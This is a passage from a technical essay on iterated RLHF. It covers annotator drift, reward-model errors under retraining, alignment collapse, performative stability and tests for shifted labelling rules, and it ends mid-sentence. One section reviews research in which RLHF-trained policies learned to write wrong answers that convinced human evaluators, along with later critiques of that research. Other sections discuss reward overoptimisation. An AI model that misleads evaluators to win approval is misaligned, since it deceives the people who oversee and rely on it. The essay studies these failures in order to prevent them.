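After V12, Nie and colleagues changed both the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data to reduce the use of emoji. If the new guidelines required annotators to count heavy emoji use against a response, annotators would judge some old pairs differently, so the labelling rule would have changed. A new mix of data changes which pairs the reward model learns from, but not how annotators judge them. For example, Meta's reward model favoured English responses even when users wrote in Hindi. To correct this, the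 team collected extra comparisons and added fine-tuning examples, neither of which required annotators to adopt a new standard, and failures of this kind fell from 75% to 1.5%.

Meta's annotators also answered questions about individual responses. The team revised these questions as users gave feedback, the product gained features and the model developed new faults. It kept two questions throughout, on whether the model had wrongly refused a request and whether the response was built from a stock phrase or pattern. A new question might also affect the comparisons by drawing annotators' attention to a fault they used to overlook.

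Nie and colleagues say their batches are compatible because the guidelines were consistent. But V12 came out between the last two batches, so most of the comparisons predate the guideline changes that followed it. The batch table can't show whether labels collected under the revised guidelines conflict with the earlier ones.

Written guidelines also leave much to the annotators' judgement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that Bai and colleagues mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them by how often they agreed. In such a project, replacing the annotators can change the labelling rule even if nobody edits the instructions. Meta's entrance test for Llama 2 offered some protection, because new annotators also had to agree with the team. A 2022 DeepMind project asked narrower questions, such as whether a response offered financial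 advice, which left less room for personal taste.

A change of annotators can have a large effect on the labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two datasets of human ratings. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who dismissed such annotators between rounds could therefore change the labelling rule even if everyone who stayed judged as before. However, these ratings often concerned contested values, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

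### Telling drift from noise

Individual annotators often contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators judged 75 pairs twice and preferred the same response both times in 68% of them. They did so in 73.9% of the pairs where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% of those where they had called it slightly better.

These reversals don't show that anyone's taste had changed. The labelling rule is a probability, and an annotator who chooses a response with probability $p$ makes the same choice twice with probability

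$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

At $p = 0.8$, self-agreement is 68%, so annotators with fixed tastes could have produced the observed figure. If a better policy generated pairs that were harder to tell apart, with $p = 2/3$, self-agreement would drop to 56% under the same rule.

A change in taste should make more labels move in one direction than in the other. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, offers a small example. Two annotators marked the passages they found annoying, and each labelled 80 passages a second time without being told they were repeats. One annotator gave 61 passages the same label; three changed to "annoying" and four changed from it, which looks like noise.

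The other annotator repeated 67 labels, but found 5.6% of passages from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so there is no sign that this annotator gradually tired of the pattern. This annotator's standard seems to have changed between sessions. Two annotators are too few to show how common this is, and neither spent months reading the phrases one model uses most, which would be more likely to tire them.

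Asking annotators whether their preferences have changed may not help. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal halved, and the models' accuracy at predicting choices barely changed. A developer who tracks only accuracy could miss a substantial change in the labels.

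### Errors that annotators miss

A policy might also learn to write wrong answers that look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with reading questions and programming problems. For each reading question, the model read a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. They compared a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments with one trained on general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed two simple tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

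The researchers then asked 35 people to judge the reading answers within three minutes each, and 10 programming students to judge the code within ten minutes. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Correctness barely improved, but evaluators approved more answers:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
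|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. Most evaluators made more mistakes on the later model's answers.

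Whether the labelling rule changed depends on what the causal graph contains. Leaving out the prompts, a graph with only true quality is:

```
selection variable (new policy)  →  true quality, label
true quality                     →  label
```

This graph needs a selection arrow into the label, because evaluators approved 41% of wrong answers from one policy and 65% from the other. An analyst who used it would conclude that the labelling rule had changed. The alternative is to include the text and the quality that people perceive in it:

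```
selection variable (new policy)  →  response
response                         →  true quality, perceived quality
perceived quality                →  label
```

No selection arrow points into the label here, because the evaluators respond to perceived quality as before. The new policy's wrong answers look better to them. Suppose evaluators approve 80% of wrong answers with a persuasive argument and 20% of those with a clumsy one. If 35% of a policy's wrong answers are persuasive, evaluators approve 41% of its wrong answers. If 75% are persuasive, they approve 65%. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the first row of the table without any change in how people judge.

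The result is probably an input shift, since the same people judged both policies' answers during one study. A developer who wants to predict approval can therefore keep using the old labels as evidence of how people react to a given text. But those labels have become a worse measure of correctness, and collecting more from the same people under the same time limit would not fix that. Giving annotators more time or better tools might, but that would deliberately change the labelling rule.

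Later work cast doubt on whether ordinary RLHF produces such policies. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* re-examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the reading questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models never saw the passages. This setup gave the policy little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

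The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The choice of language model or the reasoning step therefore mattered too.

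*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that leaving the passages out of the reward model's input was realistic, because people with little time can't check a long source either. This is partly convincing, since the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and evaluators had three minutes. But the evaluators could still consult the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

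The critics did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three setups. Their results don't overturn the finding that people approved more of these policies' wrong answers, but they weaken the claim that a standard training process would create the problem to the same extent. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Preferences shaped by the model

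People's tastes may also move towards what they read most. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a model that trains on outputs its users have chosen, while the users' preferences adapt to the model. Each output $x$ has features $\varphi(x)$, such as its tone or topic, and a vector $w_t$ describes how much users like each feature in round $t$. Users choose among $K$ outputs with probability

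$$P(x_k \text{ is chosen}) = \frac{e^{\tau \langle w_t, \varphi(x_k)\rangle}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\tau \langle w_t, \varphi(x_j)\rangle}}.$$

The inner product $\langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$ is the reward, and $\tau$ sets how strongly it affects the choice. With two outputs, this is the Bradley–Terry model. If $c_t$ is the distribution of chosen outputs, the next model and the users' next preferences are

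$$p_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}} + \eta\, c_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,w_t + \alpha\, \bar\varphi(p_{t+1}).$$

Here $\eta$ is the share of training data that comes from users' choices, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed set of reference data, $\bar\varphi$ is the average of the features in the new model's outputs, and $\alpha$ is how fast users adapt.

Suppose users like plain text slightly more than lists, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, but the model uses lists in 90% of its responses. Let $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, with no reference data and a very large choice of responses. If tastes stayed fixed, the odds of a list would fall by about 10% per round, and plain text would become more common than lists after 22 rounds. If tastes adapt, the model still uses lists 89% of the time after one round, but the users' weights have moved to 0.46 for plain text and 0.54 for lists. The model's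 initial habit has led users to prefer lists, so their choices make lists more common from then on.

Here the labelling rule itself changes, because the same users would vote differently on the same pair. The causal graph needs an arrow from the responses people read in round 1 to their tastes in round 2. A policy could then influence later labels even on pairs it didn't generate.

Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, any single output can take over if the model and its users start close enough to it. With enough reference data, the system instead settles into one final state regardless of where it starts. Their guarantee requires

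$$\eta\,(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, \qquad L_p = 2e^{2\tau}(2+e^{2\tau}), \qquad L_w = 2\tau e^{4\tau}.$$

This condition is very strict. Even if users chose almost at random, fewer than a sixth of the training examples could come from their choices. At $\tau = 5$, the value in the main experiments, the limit is about one in ten billion. The constants describe a worst case, but in practice an image model with 10% of its data from simulated choices kept producing its ten classes in roughly equal numbers.

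Without reference data, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds when the simulated users started out preferring aeroplanes. But this run is weak evidence about changing tastes, because $\alpha$ was 0.01 and 82% of the preference vector still came from its starting value after 20 rounds. Fixed tastes would have pushed the model the same way. No people took part in the experiments, and the drift in tastes towards the model's output was an assumption.

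Studies have found that using AI changes people's attitudes towards it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Hale and Summerfield, 2025) reports randomised trials with 3,534 participants. Over four weeks with a chatbot that sought a relationship, how much people liked using it and how much they wanted to continue diverged. They also came to see it as relatively more of a friend than a tool. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for this in future. They made the choice immediately afterwards, so these two experiments don't show whether the change lasts.

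These results make some change in users' preferences plausible, but they don't show that people come to prefer whichever style a model uses most. To test that, a developer would need to collect repeated choices between the same pairs of responses.

### Harsher verdicts, steady choices

The best evidence that comparisons stay stable comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a Chatbot Arena study of unchanged models that covers 1.26 million blind votes. In 2024, the share of votes in which people rated both answers bad rose by 1.9 percentage points a month. When voters did choose a winner, the stronger model's share of those votes changed by 0.0 points a month, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point.

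Both results can hold if voters reject both answers when even the better one falls below some threshold, and otherwise choose the better one. Raising the threshold would produce more rejections but need not change which answer they prefer. Voters might instead have become better at noticing flaws, and the data can't separate these explanations. Harder prompts could also contribute, but controlling for the recorded features of prompts and conversations only reduced the monthly rise over the whole period from 1.71 to 1.57 points.

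Turnover among voters isn't the main cause either. When the analysis compared each voter's votes over time, the rise was 1.9 points a month, although it identified voters by network address, which several people can share. The later newcomers arrived, the harsher they were from their first recorded vote. Within the same month, votes from people who had already voted at least ten times were also 2.6 points more likely to reject both answers.

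People's judgements can also become more favourable with experience. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful over successive sessions. They were getting to know one chatbot, whereas Arena voters saw many models and could learn to expect more from all of them.

Arena's comparisons were less stable during 2023, when the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points before levelling off, though there were few votes then and most of the models were early ones. Changes in opposite directions for different pairs of models can also offset each other in the overall share.

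For RLHF, the result favours keeping old comparisons over old judgements of single responses, because annotators can choose between two answers whatever their threshold. Meta's question about stock phrases depends on that threshold, so annotators may mark more responses as formulaic in a later round because they have become less tolerant, even if the policy uses such phrases no more often than before.

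## Does retraining on new comparisons remove a reward model's errors or entrench them?

If annotators choose between responses in much the same way from one round to the next, new comparisons should correct an old reward model's errors, because training pushes the policy to write the kinds of responses that the model overrates. Suppose better answers in round 1 tended to contain lists, so the reward model rewards lists. Policy 2 then writes lists for questions that need a paragraph. Annotators reject these lists in favour of better answers, and a reward model trained on their choices stops rewarding lists.

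The argument predates RLHF for language models. In 2011 Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed dataset aggregation for systems that learn by copying an expert, such as a self-driving car. A small mistake can take the car somewhere the expert never drove, where it has no examples to copy. They let the learner act, asked the expert what to do in the situations it reached, added the answers to all the earlier data and retrained. In RLHF, the annotators act as the expert and the policy's responses are the new situations.

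De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine explained the idea in causal terms in 2019. A car that copies human drivers may learn to brake whenever its dashboard brake light is on, because the two occur together in the recordings. Once the car drives itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car fails to brake for a pedestrian. Running the policy is an intervention that breaks the correlation between the light and pedestrians, and the results show which of the two a driver should respond to.

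### Accurate reward models that train bad policies

To see what happens without new comparisons, Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, used simulated robots whose true reward is a known formula. The formula labelled 52,326 comparisons of behaviour that ranged from expert to random. The team trained a reward model on these labels, then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one:

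| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model scored the worse policy above the better one, so the fault lay in the reward, not in policy training. In nearly every example of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller absolute distance. The two distances are the same in front of the face, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the patient's head. The test examples came from the same kinds of behaviour as the training examples, so high accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

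A comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would contradict this rule, and the trained policy's behaviour should provide such comparisons. Tien and colleagues tested this in an appendix. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten examples of the latest policy's behaviour, compared them with one another and with the original examples, and added the results to the data. They then trained the reward model and the policy further. Test error stayed very low, but the policies remained poor.

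They call this a preliminary exploration and don't explain the failure. A shortage of new data is an unlikely cause. Even with their largest starting set of 324 examples, adding ten new ones produces 3,285 new comparisons, so 50 rounds would add about three times as many comparisons as the project started with. But the reward model and the policy continued from their previous state in every round, and later experiments with language models suggest that this makes recovery harder.

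### New pairs have to differ in the false cue

The argument that retraining removes errors depends on a condition that a policy can easily break. Suppose annotators don't care about lists. In round 1, half the responses have lists, so in 500 of 1,000 pairs only one response has a list. That response wins 65% of the time because better answers happen to have lists more often. By round 2, lists no longer accompany better answers, so the response with the list wins only 50% of such pairs.

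If policy 2 uses lists in 70% of its responses, 420 of the next 1,000 pairs have a list in only one response. Pooling the two rounds lowers the list's win rate to 58%, and further rounds would lower it more. If policy 2 uses lists in 98% of its responses, only 39 pairs differ in this way, and the pooled rate falls only to 64%. Training on round 2 alone would not be reliable either, because a win rate estimated from 39 pairs has a margin of error of 16 points.

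The developer could instead compare each new response with one from policy 1. About 500 of every 1,000 pairs would then have a list in only one response, even if policy 2 used lists in almost every response. The drawback is that pairing a better policy with a worse one makes style correlate with quality.

### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the whole cycle four times with language models. A fixed gold reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the gold labels had 70 million in most experiments. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new reward model trained on the labels. The policy then trained against the new reward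 model with PPO, usually restarting from the original supervised model.

In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200 nats, even as training raised the reward model's own score. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive at that distance. The gap between the two scores narrowed with each round, but by less after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

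Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the earlier comparisons. Training on all of them gave the best gold scores, most clearly between 50 and 200 nats. Most of this advantage probably came from having more data, rather than from the older comparisons being valuable in themselves. By round 4 the pooled dataset had 4,000 comparisons, while the latest round had only 1,000. Another method kept the total at 1,000 by sampling from every round, and it did only slightly better than using the latest round alone.

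The runs that used only the latest round are also the clearest evidence for collecting fresh comparisons. Their reward models were trained on no more data in round 4 than in round 1, yet the policies no longer collapsed at large distances. Better annotators could have contributed to the benefit that Bai and colleagues found from newer data in 2022, but here the same gold model labelled every round. However, the result rests on only four repetitions, compared with eight for the other settings.

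An error can persist in the policy after new comparisons have removed it from the reward model. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in rounds 3 and 4. Policies that restarted from the supervised model improved in every round, with comparisons sampled the same way. Wolf and colleagues attribute the difference to a loss of variety during prolonged training. A policy that writes nearly the same response each time leaves few distinct responses for a better reward model to score. Starting partway between the old starting point and the latest policy worked better on average, but it did not fix the runs that had gone most wrong.

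Averaging the scores or parameters of the reward models from all rounds did not clearly beat using the newest model alone. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score performed almost as well as pooling the data by the fourth round.

These policies trained with an unusually weak KL penalty. Its weight was 0.0001, whereas developers usually choose between 0.01 and 0.1, and the training curves of Bai and colleagues suggest a distance of about 25 nats, far short of 200. The smaller models also learned from a gold model that, like them, gives each response a single score, whereas human choices may not fit any single score. And because the experiment measured overall reward, it can't show whether a particular false cue, such as length, disappeared or merely mattered less.

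### Alignment collapse

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) gives a more pessimistic account. It treats training in rounds as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by retraining on the policy's output. Changing the policy changes the next dataset, and so the next reward model, but ordinary policy training raises the score under the current reward model as if that model were fixed.

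Gauthier and colleagues ask what training would look like if it aimed at the score after retraining. The slope of that score has two parts. One is the usual effect of writing responses that the reward model already scores highly. The other runs through the reward model's parameters: the new responses shift the parameters, and the shift changes the scores. They prove that including both parts is equivalent to ordinary training on an adjusted reward,

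$$\tilde r(x,a) = r(x,a) + \langle g,\, I(x,a)\rangle.$$

Here $I(x,a)$ describes how the reward model's parameters would move if response $a$ had slightly more weight in the training data, and $g$ is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average score. The second term, which they call parameter steering, therefore measures how much the policy's scores after retraining would rise or fall if the policy wrote this response now. In a simplified version they use in most of their experiments, this term is negative for responses the reward model overrates and positive for those it underrates.

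With a squared-error loss, a policy trained to maximize its score after the reward model is retrained gains nothing on average by manipulating the retraining to inflate that score. If the reward model can add a constant to all its scores, full retraining makes its errors on the policy's responses average zero. The responses' average score then equals their average true quality, so the policy can raise the average score only by raising the average quality. This argument requires full retraining, and it does not carry over to a reward model trained on comparisons, which has no such constant to fit because only differences in score affect its loss.

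Ordinary training leaves out the steering term, and Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse. Their two accounts of it don't quite match. In the main text, they say retraining on exploitative responses reinforces the errors the policy exploits. In an appendix, they say retraining may correct those errors, but by then the policy has shifted to other responses that the reward model overrates. The second account is closer to what Meta saw in CharacterFlywheel, where each reward model did well on the month of data just added and poorly on the next month's, although the prompts and product also changed during those months.

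Their controlled experiment also favours the second account. Each response was a point with ten coordinates, and its true quality fell quickly with distance from one ideal point. The reward model, a network with two layers of 32 units, learned from the 50 most recent samples, five of them new at each of 4,000 steps. Under ordinary training, the policy approached the ideal point and then drifted away. With the steering term, which was calculated from the true quality, the policy came close to the ideal point and stayed there.

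Two simpler changes did nearly as well. Widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and so did keeping every sample from the start of training, even with the small network. Keeping only the latest 500 samples did not reliably help. In this simulation, collapse required a reward model that was both too small and trained on too short a history. Keeping all the old samples left the feedback loop in place but still largely stopped the collapse, which suggests that retraining itself was not reinforcing the errors.

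Enlarging a reward model does not always fix its errors. Tien and colleagues found that, with data fixed in advance, a reward model with more capacity matched the true reward more closely on its training examples but less closely on the behaviour of the trained policy. Extra capacity seems to help when new samples keep exposing the model's errors, but it can do harm without them.

### The steering correction on Llama-3.2-1B

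The team also tested the correction on the language model Llama-3.2-1B. At each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight short responses to a prompt, a rule selected one, and the policy trained on it. A frozen copy of the original model served as the annotator, favoring responses whose words it assigned higher probability. The reward model learned from the annotator's comparison of the selected response with one the annotator had generated.

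Ordinary training selected the response with the highest reward-model score. The oracle-aware version added a correction based on the oracle's own opinion of each candidate. Another version did without the oracle and estimated the correction from the reward model's last update. If the update had lowered a response's score relative to the oracle's response, the reward model had probably been overrating it. The estimate had the right sign in 93% of cases. An AI judge then compared the policies' answers to 817 questions that test truthfulness:

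| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle-aware against ordinary | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Oracle-free against ordinary | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Oracle-aware against oracle-free | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The largest advantage over ordinary training came from information that ordinary training lacked. A developer would need annotators to judge all eight candidates at every step to reproduce the oracle-aware version with people. A fairer baseline would use those same judgements and simply train on the candidate that the annotators liked best.

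Developers could use only the oracle-free version, and the evidence for it is thin. Almost half the comparisons were ties. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. All the training runs used one random seed, so we don't know how much the results would vary with other seeds.

The design also made the reward model likely to fail, because only its final layer was trained on the new comparisons. The oracle rewarded probable text, while the judge assessed answers for truthfulness, so the evaluation measured something neither method had directly trained for. The results suggest that the correction helps, but they don't establish that ordinary retraining made this language model worse, because none of the comparisons between methods includes the policy from before training.

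### Retraining that overshoots

An example with invented numbers shows why the reward model's capacity matters, and why it matters how far back its training data goes. Suppose annotators like responses of 240 words best, and their reward falls with the square of the distance from that length. The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word, so it can't represent a best length. Policy 1 averages 200 words, and every later policy starts again from policy 1. To keep the algebra exact, lengths are normally distributed with the same variance in every round.

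The amount per word that fits best is then proportional to $240 - L_t$, where $L_t$ is the current policy's average length. KL-regularised training moves the next policy away from 200 words in proportion to that amount. If the two constants multiply to 1.5, the average length follows

$$L_{t+1} = 200 + 1.5\,(240 - L_t).$$

If the reward model instead trains on all the rounds so far, the average of the earlier lengths takes the place of $L_t$:

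| Reward model trains on | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | 200 | 260 | 170 | 305 | 102.5 |
| All rounds | 200 | 260 | 215 | 222.5 | 223.4 |

Policy 1 writes responses that are too short, so the first reward model learns that longer ones are better, and policy 2 then writes responses that are too long. The next reward model learns that shorter ones are better. Each model is right about the responses in its data but not about those its policy goes on to write. The swings in length grow if the reward model forgets earlier rounds, but the length settles at 224 words if it retains them.

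A reward model that could represent the best length would take the policy to the same average in a single round, if it had enough data to learn the curve. The KL penalty accounts for the remaining gap to the ideal of 240 words. Doubling the penalty would halve the 1.5 to 0.75. The swings would then die out even when training on the latest round alone, but the policy would settle at 217 words, further from the ideal.

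### When a model reproduces itself

At 224 words the process has reached a fixed point. The policy produces comparisons, the best-fitting reward model for those comparisons leads back to the same policy, and retraining changes nothing. Researchers call such a model performatively stable. The term comes from the study of performative prediction, which deals with models whose use changes the data they predict. A navigation app, for example, can make a road slow by predicting that it will be fast. As Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, define it, a stable model $\theta^*$ satisfies

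$$\theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $D(\theta^*)$ is the distribution of data after deployment and $\ell$ is the training loss. In words, no other model fits the data better than the one whose deployment produced them. For RLHF, $\theta$ stands for the reward model, and deploying it means training a policy against it and collecting comparisons of the responses.

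Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data change only slightly when the model changes. Farina and Perdomo express this condition as a ratio $\rho$, which increases with the data's sensitivity to the model and must be below 1. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\rho$. In the length example, the corresponding factor is 1.5 with the weaker penalty and 0.75 with the stronger one.

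Small changes in a reward model can change the policy sharply. If a policy uses lists in half its responses, an extra 0.01 of reward for lists raises their share by about 2.5 percentage points at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 5 at $\beta = 0.05$. Heavier optimisation (a smaller $\beta$) therefore makes retraining less likely to settle. Farina and Perdomo also note that a stable model may not exist if the data change abruptly when a prediction crosses a threshold. Best-of-K selection can change abruptly on each prompt, since a tiny change in scores can replace the winning response, but these changes should partly average out over many prompts.

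A stable reward model isn't necessarily a good one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, distinguish stability from optimality. No other model has a lower loss on the data a stable model produces, but another model might have a lower loss on the data its own deployment would produce. In general, neither property implies the other. A reward model can also be stable because the new comparisons don't test its errors. If every response contains a list, retraining from the previous model may preserve an inflated score for lists indefinitely. This would look like success to the developer, who would see good accuracy on new comparisons and little change between rounds.

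### Which features does retraining favour?

Whether retraining filters out a model's early mistakes depends on what else drives the outcome. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, takes the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch. Better videos hold viewers for longer, whatever the platform predicts. The platform also promotes the videos with the highest predictions, which raises their watch time. The average outcome for item $x$ is

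$$\alpha f^*(x) + k f_t(x),$$

where $f^*$ is the stable signal, such as the quality of the video, $f_t$ is the current prediction, and $k$ is the strength of the feedback. A model that minimises squared error predicts this average, and a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions shrinks it:

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + k f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

The fixed point is $\alpha f^* / (1+\delta-k)$, a multiple of the stable signal. Each round multiplies the predictions' distance from it by $k/(1+\delta)$. If this factor lies between −1 and 1, the first model's errors fade away, even when feedback is much stronger than the signal. For example, with $k = 3$ and $\delta = 6$, the distance shrinks to three-sevenths of its previous value each round, and the predictions approach a quarter of $\alpha f^*$, which ranks the videos correctly but has the wrong scale.

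On this account, retraining favours features that predict the outcome for reasons independent of the model, and a false cue with no such support disappears. But retraining can also amplify a signal where feedback is strong. Suppose two kinds of item have equally strong signals and there is no penalty, but the feedback strength $k$ is 0.8 for one and zero for the other. Retraining then settles on predictions five times as large for the first kind as for the second. If annotators came to like what the policy showed them, a faint preference for lists could grow into a strong one in the same way.

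If the labelling rule is fixed, the reward model does not affect how annotators judge a given pair, so $k = 0$ and a single retraining reaches the fixed point. Hardt proves that this holds however much the model changes the mix of inputs, as long as every input that could appear before still can. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any function. Under those assumptions, replacing the policy would not change the best reward model, and the comparisons from round 1 would be enough.

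### Why the experiments point in different directions

Practical reward models meet none of these assumptions fully, and the experiments depart from different ones. Wolf and colleagues had only 1,000 comparisons per round, so each new round added information the reward model lacked, and errors shrank. Gauthier and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with a network too small to represent the true quality everywhere. Correcting it in one region made it wrong in another, unless the old samples kept its predictions there from changing. In the feeding task, the original examples rarely showed a spoon behind the patient's head.

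Language models satisfy the coverage assumption only in theory. They give every possible response some probability, but no dataset will contain a response that the old policy writes once in 72 billion attempts. New comparisons are the only evidence about such responses.

The results suggest that retraining is more likely to correct a reward model's errors than entrench them when the model has enough capacity and is trained on both its earlier comparisons and new pairs that differ in the false cue. Restarting the policy from the supervised model adds some protection. A false cue is most likely to survive once nearly every response contains it, but neither simulation measured a specific cue to check this. Pooling could prolong such an error because the misleading comparisons from round 1 stay in the data, as in the example with 39 informative pairs.

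Both simulations also held the labelling rule fixed, since neither Wolf and colleagues' gold model nor Gauthier and colleagues' oracle changed. The simulations therefore tested only how retraining copes with an input shift. If new instructions or changing tastes alter the labelling rule, the old and new labels in the pooled data conflict. Importance weighting, which gives more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's responses, would not remove that conflict, because it changes how much each pair counts but not its label.

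## How can one test whether last round's graph still holds?

A developer who pools old and new comparisons needs to know whether annotators still judge the same way. Five tests can help, ranging from one that needs no extra labels to one that requires a new experiment in every round.

### Scoring the new batch before retraining

Before retraining, the developer can have the old reward model predict the labels in the new batch and compare its accuracy there with its accuracy on held-out pairs from the old batch. A table in Meta's CharacterFlywheel paper reports this kind of test. A drop in accuracy shows that something has shifted, but harder pairs, unfamiliar responses and a changed labelling rule can each cause the same drop.

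Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide such a drop into three parts by comparing the two datasets on the inputs they share. The developer trains a classifier to guess which round a pair came from. Each old pair then gets a weight equal to the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new pair a weight equal to the probability that it is old. Pairs that clearly belong to one round count for almost nothing. Suppose the old reward model's accuracy is:

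| Pairs | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | Round 1 | 72% |
| Common to both rounds | Round 1 | 68% |
| Common to both rounds | Round 2 | 67% |
| Round 2 | Round 2 | 58% |

In this invented example, 4 points of the 14-point drop come from familiar pairs that are harder than the round 1 average, 1 point comes from a change in how annotators label similar pairs, and 9 points come from pairs that round 1 rarely contained. The developer should therefore collect more comparisons of the new kind and has little reason to suspect the annotators.

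The method is harder to apply to language. Given the full text, a good classifier could probably identify which policy produced most pairs, so the rounds would have few comparable pairs. Cai and colleagues let the analyst match the rounds on a few chosen features instead, such as length and topic. But if long responses contain more padding in round 2, the relation between length and label changes even though the labelling rule stays the same.

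The answer also depends on the assumed graph. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) simulates data in which only the rule linking inputs to outcomes changes, then repeats the analysis with the arrow between them reversed. In the reversed graph, that single change generally appears as two changes, one in the overall share of each outcome and one in the distribution of inputs for a given outcome.

### Tracking style in chosen and rejected responses

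The developer can also measure style features in every batch and compare them between chosen and rejected responses. For CharacterFlywheel, Nie and colleagues tracked length, formatting, emoji and yes-or-no features such as whether a response contains "I feel like". They also compared these features between the candidates that best-of-K selection accepted and those it rejected, and checked them in the policy's output after each training stage.

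Both comparisons are useful because annotators produce the first gap and the reward model produces the second. If chosen and rejected responses contain emoji equally often but most accepted candidates have them, the reward model is a likely source of the problem. The developer should calculate the gap between chosen and rejected responses before applying a length and emoji filter like Meta's.

The range of each feature matters as well as the gap. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open preference dataset, describes a policy trained against a reward model for English whose responses became substantially longer than those in the reward model's training data. The paper tentatively attributes this to a preference for longer responses in the data, which reinforcement learning exploited. A developer could detect the change in length before collecting any labels by comparing the new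 policy's responses with those in the training data.

A developer can check many features at once by training a classifier to predict, from style alone, which response was chosen, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does for its test data. If the classifier's accuracy rises from one round to the next, style has become more predictive of the label, but this test can't identify the cause.

Sometimes style and quality coincide so closely that no analysis of the existing labels can separate them. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares two ways to evaluate written work, the output designed to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. People preferred that output 66.9% of the time, but they could have been responding to its length, its content or both.

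### One label model for both rounds

Fitting a single model to both rounds turns the comparison of style features into a formal test. In its simplest form, the model is

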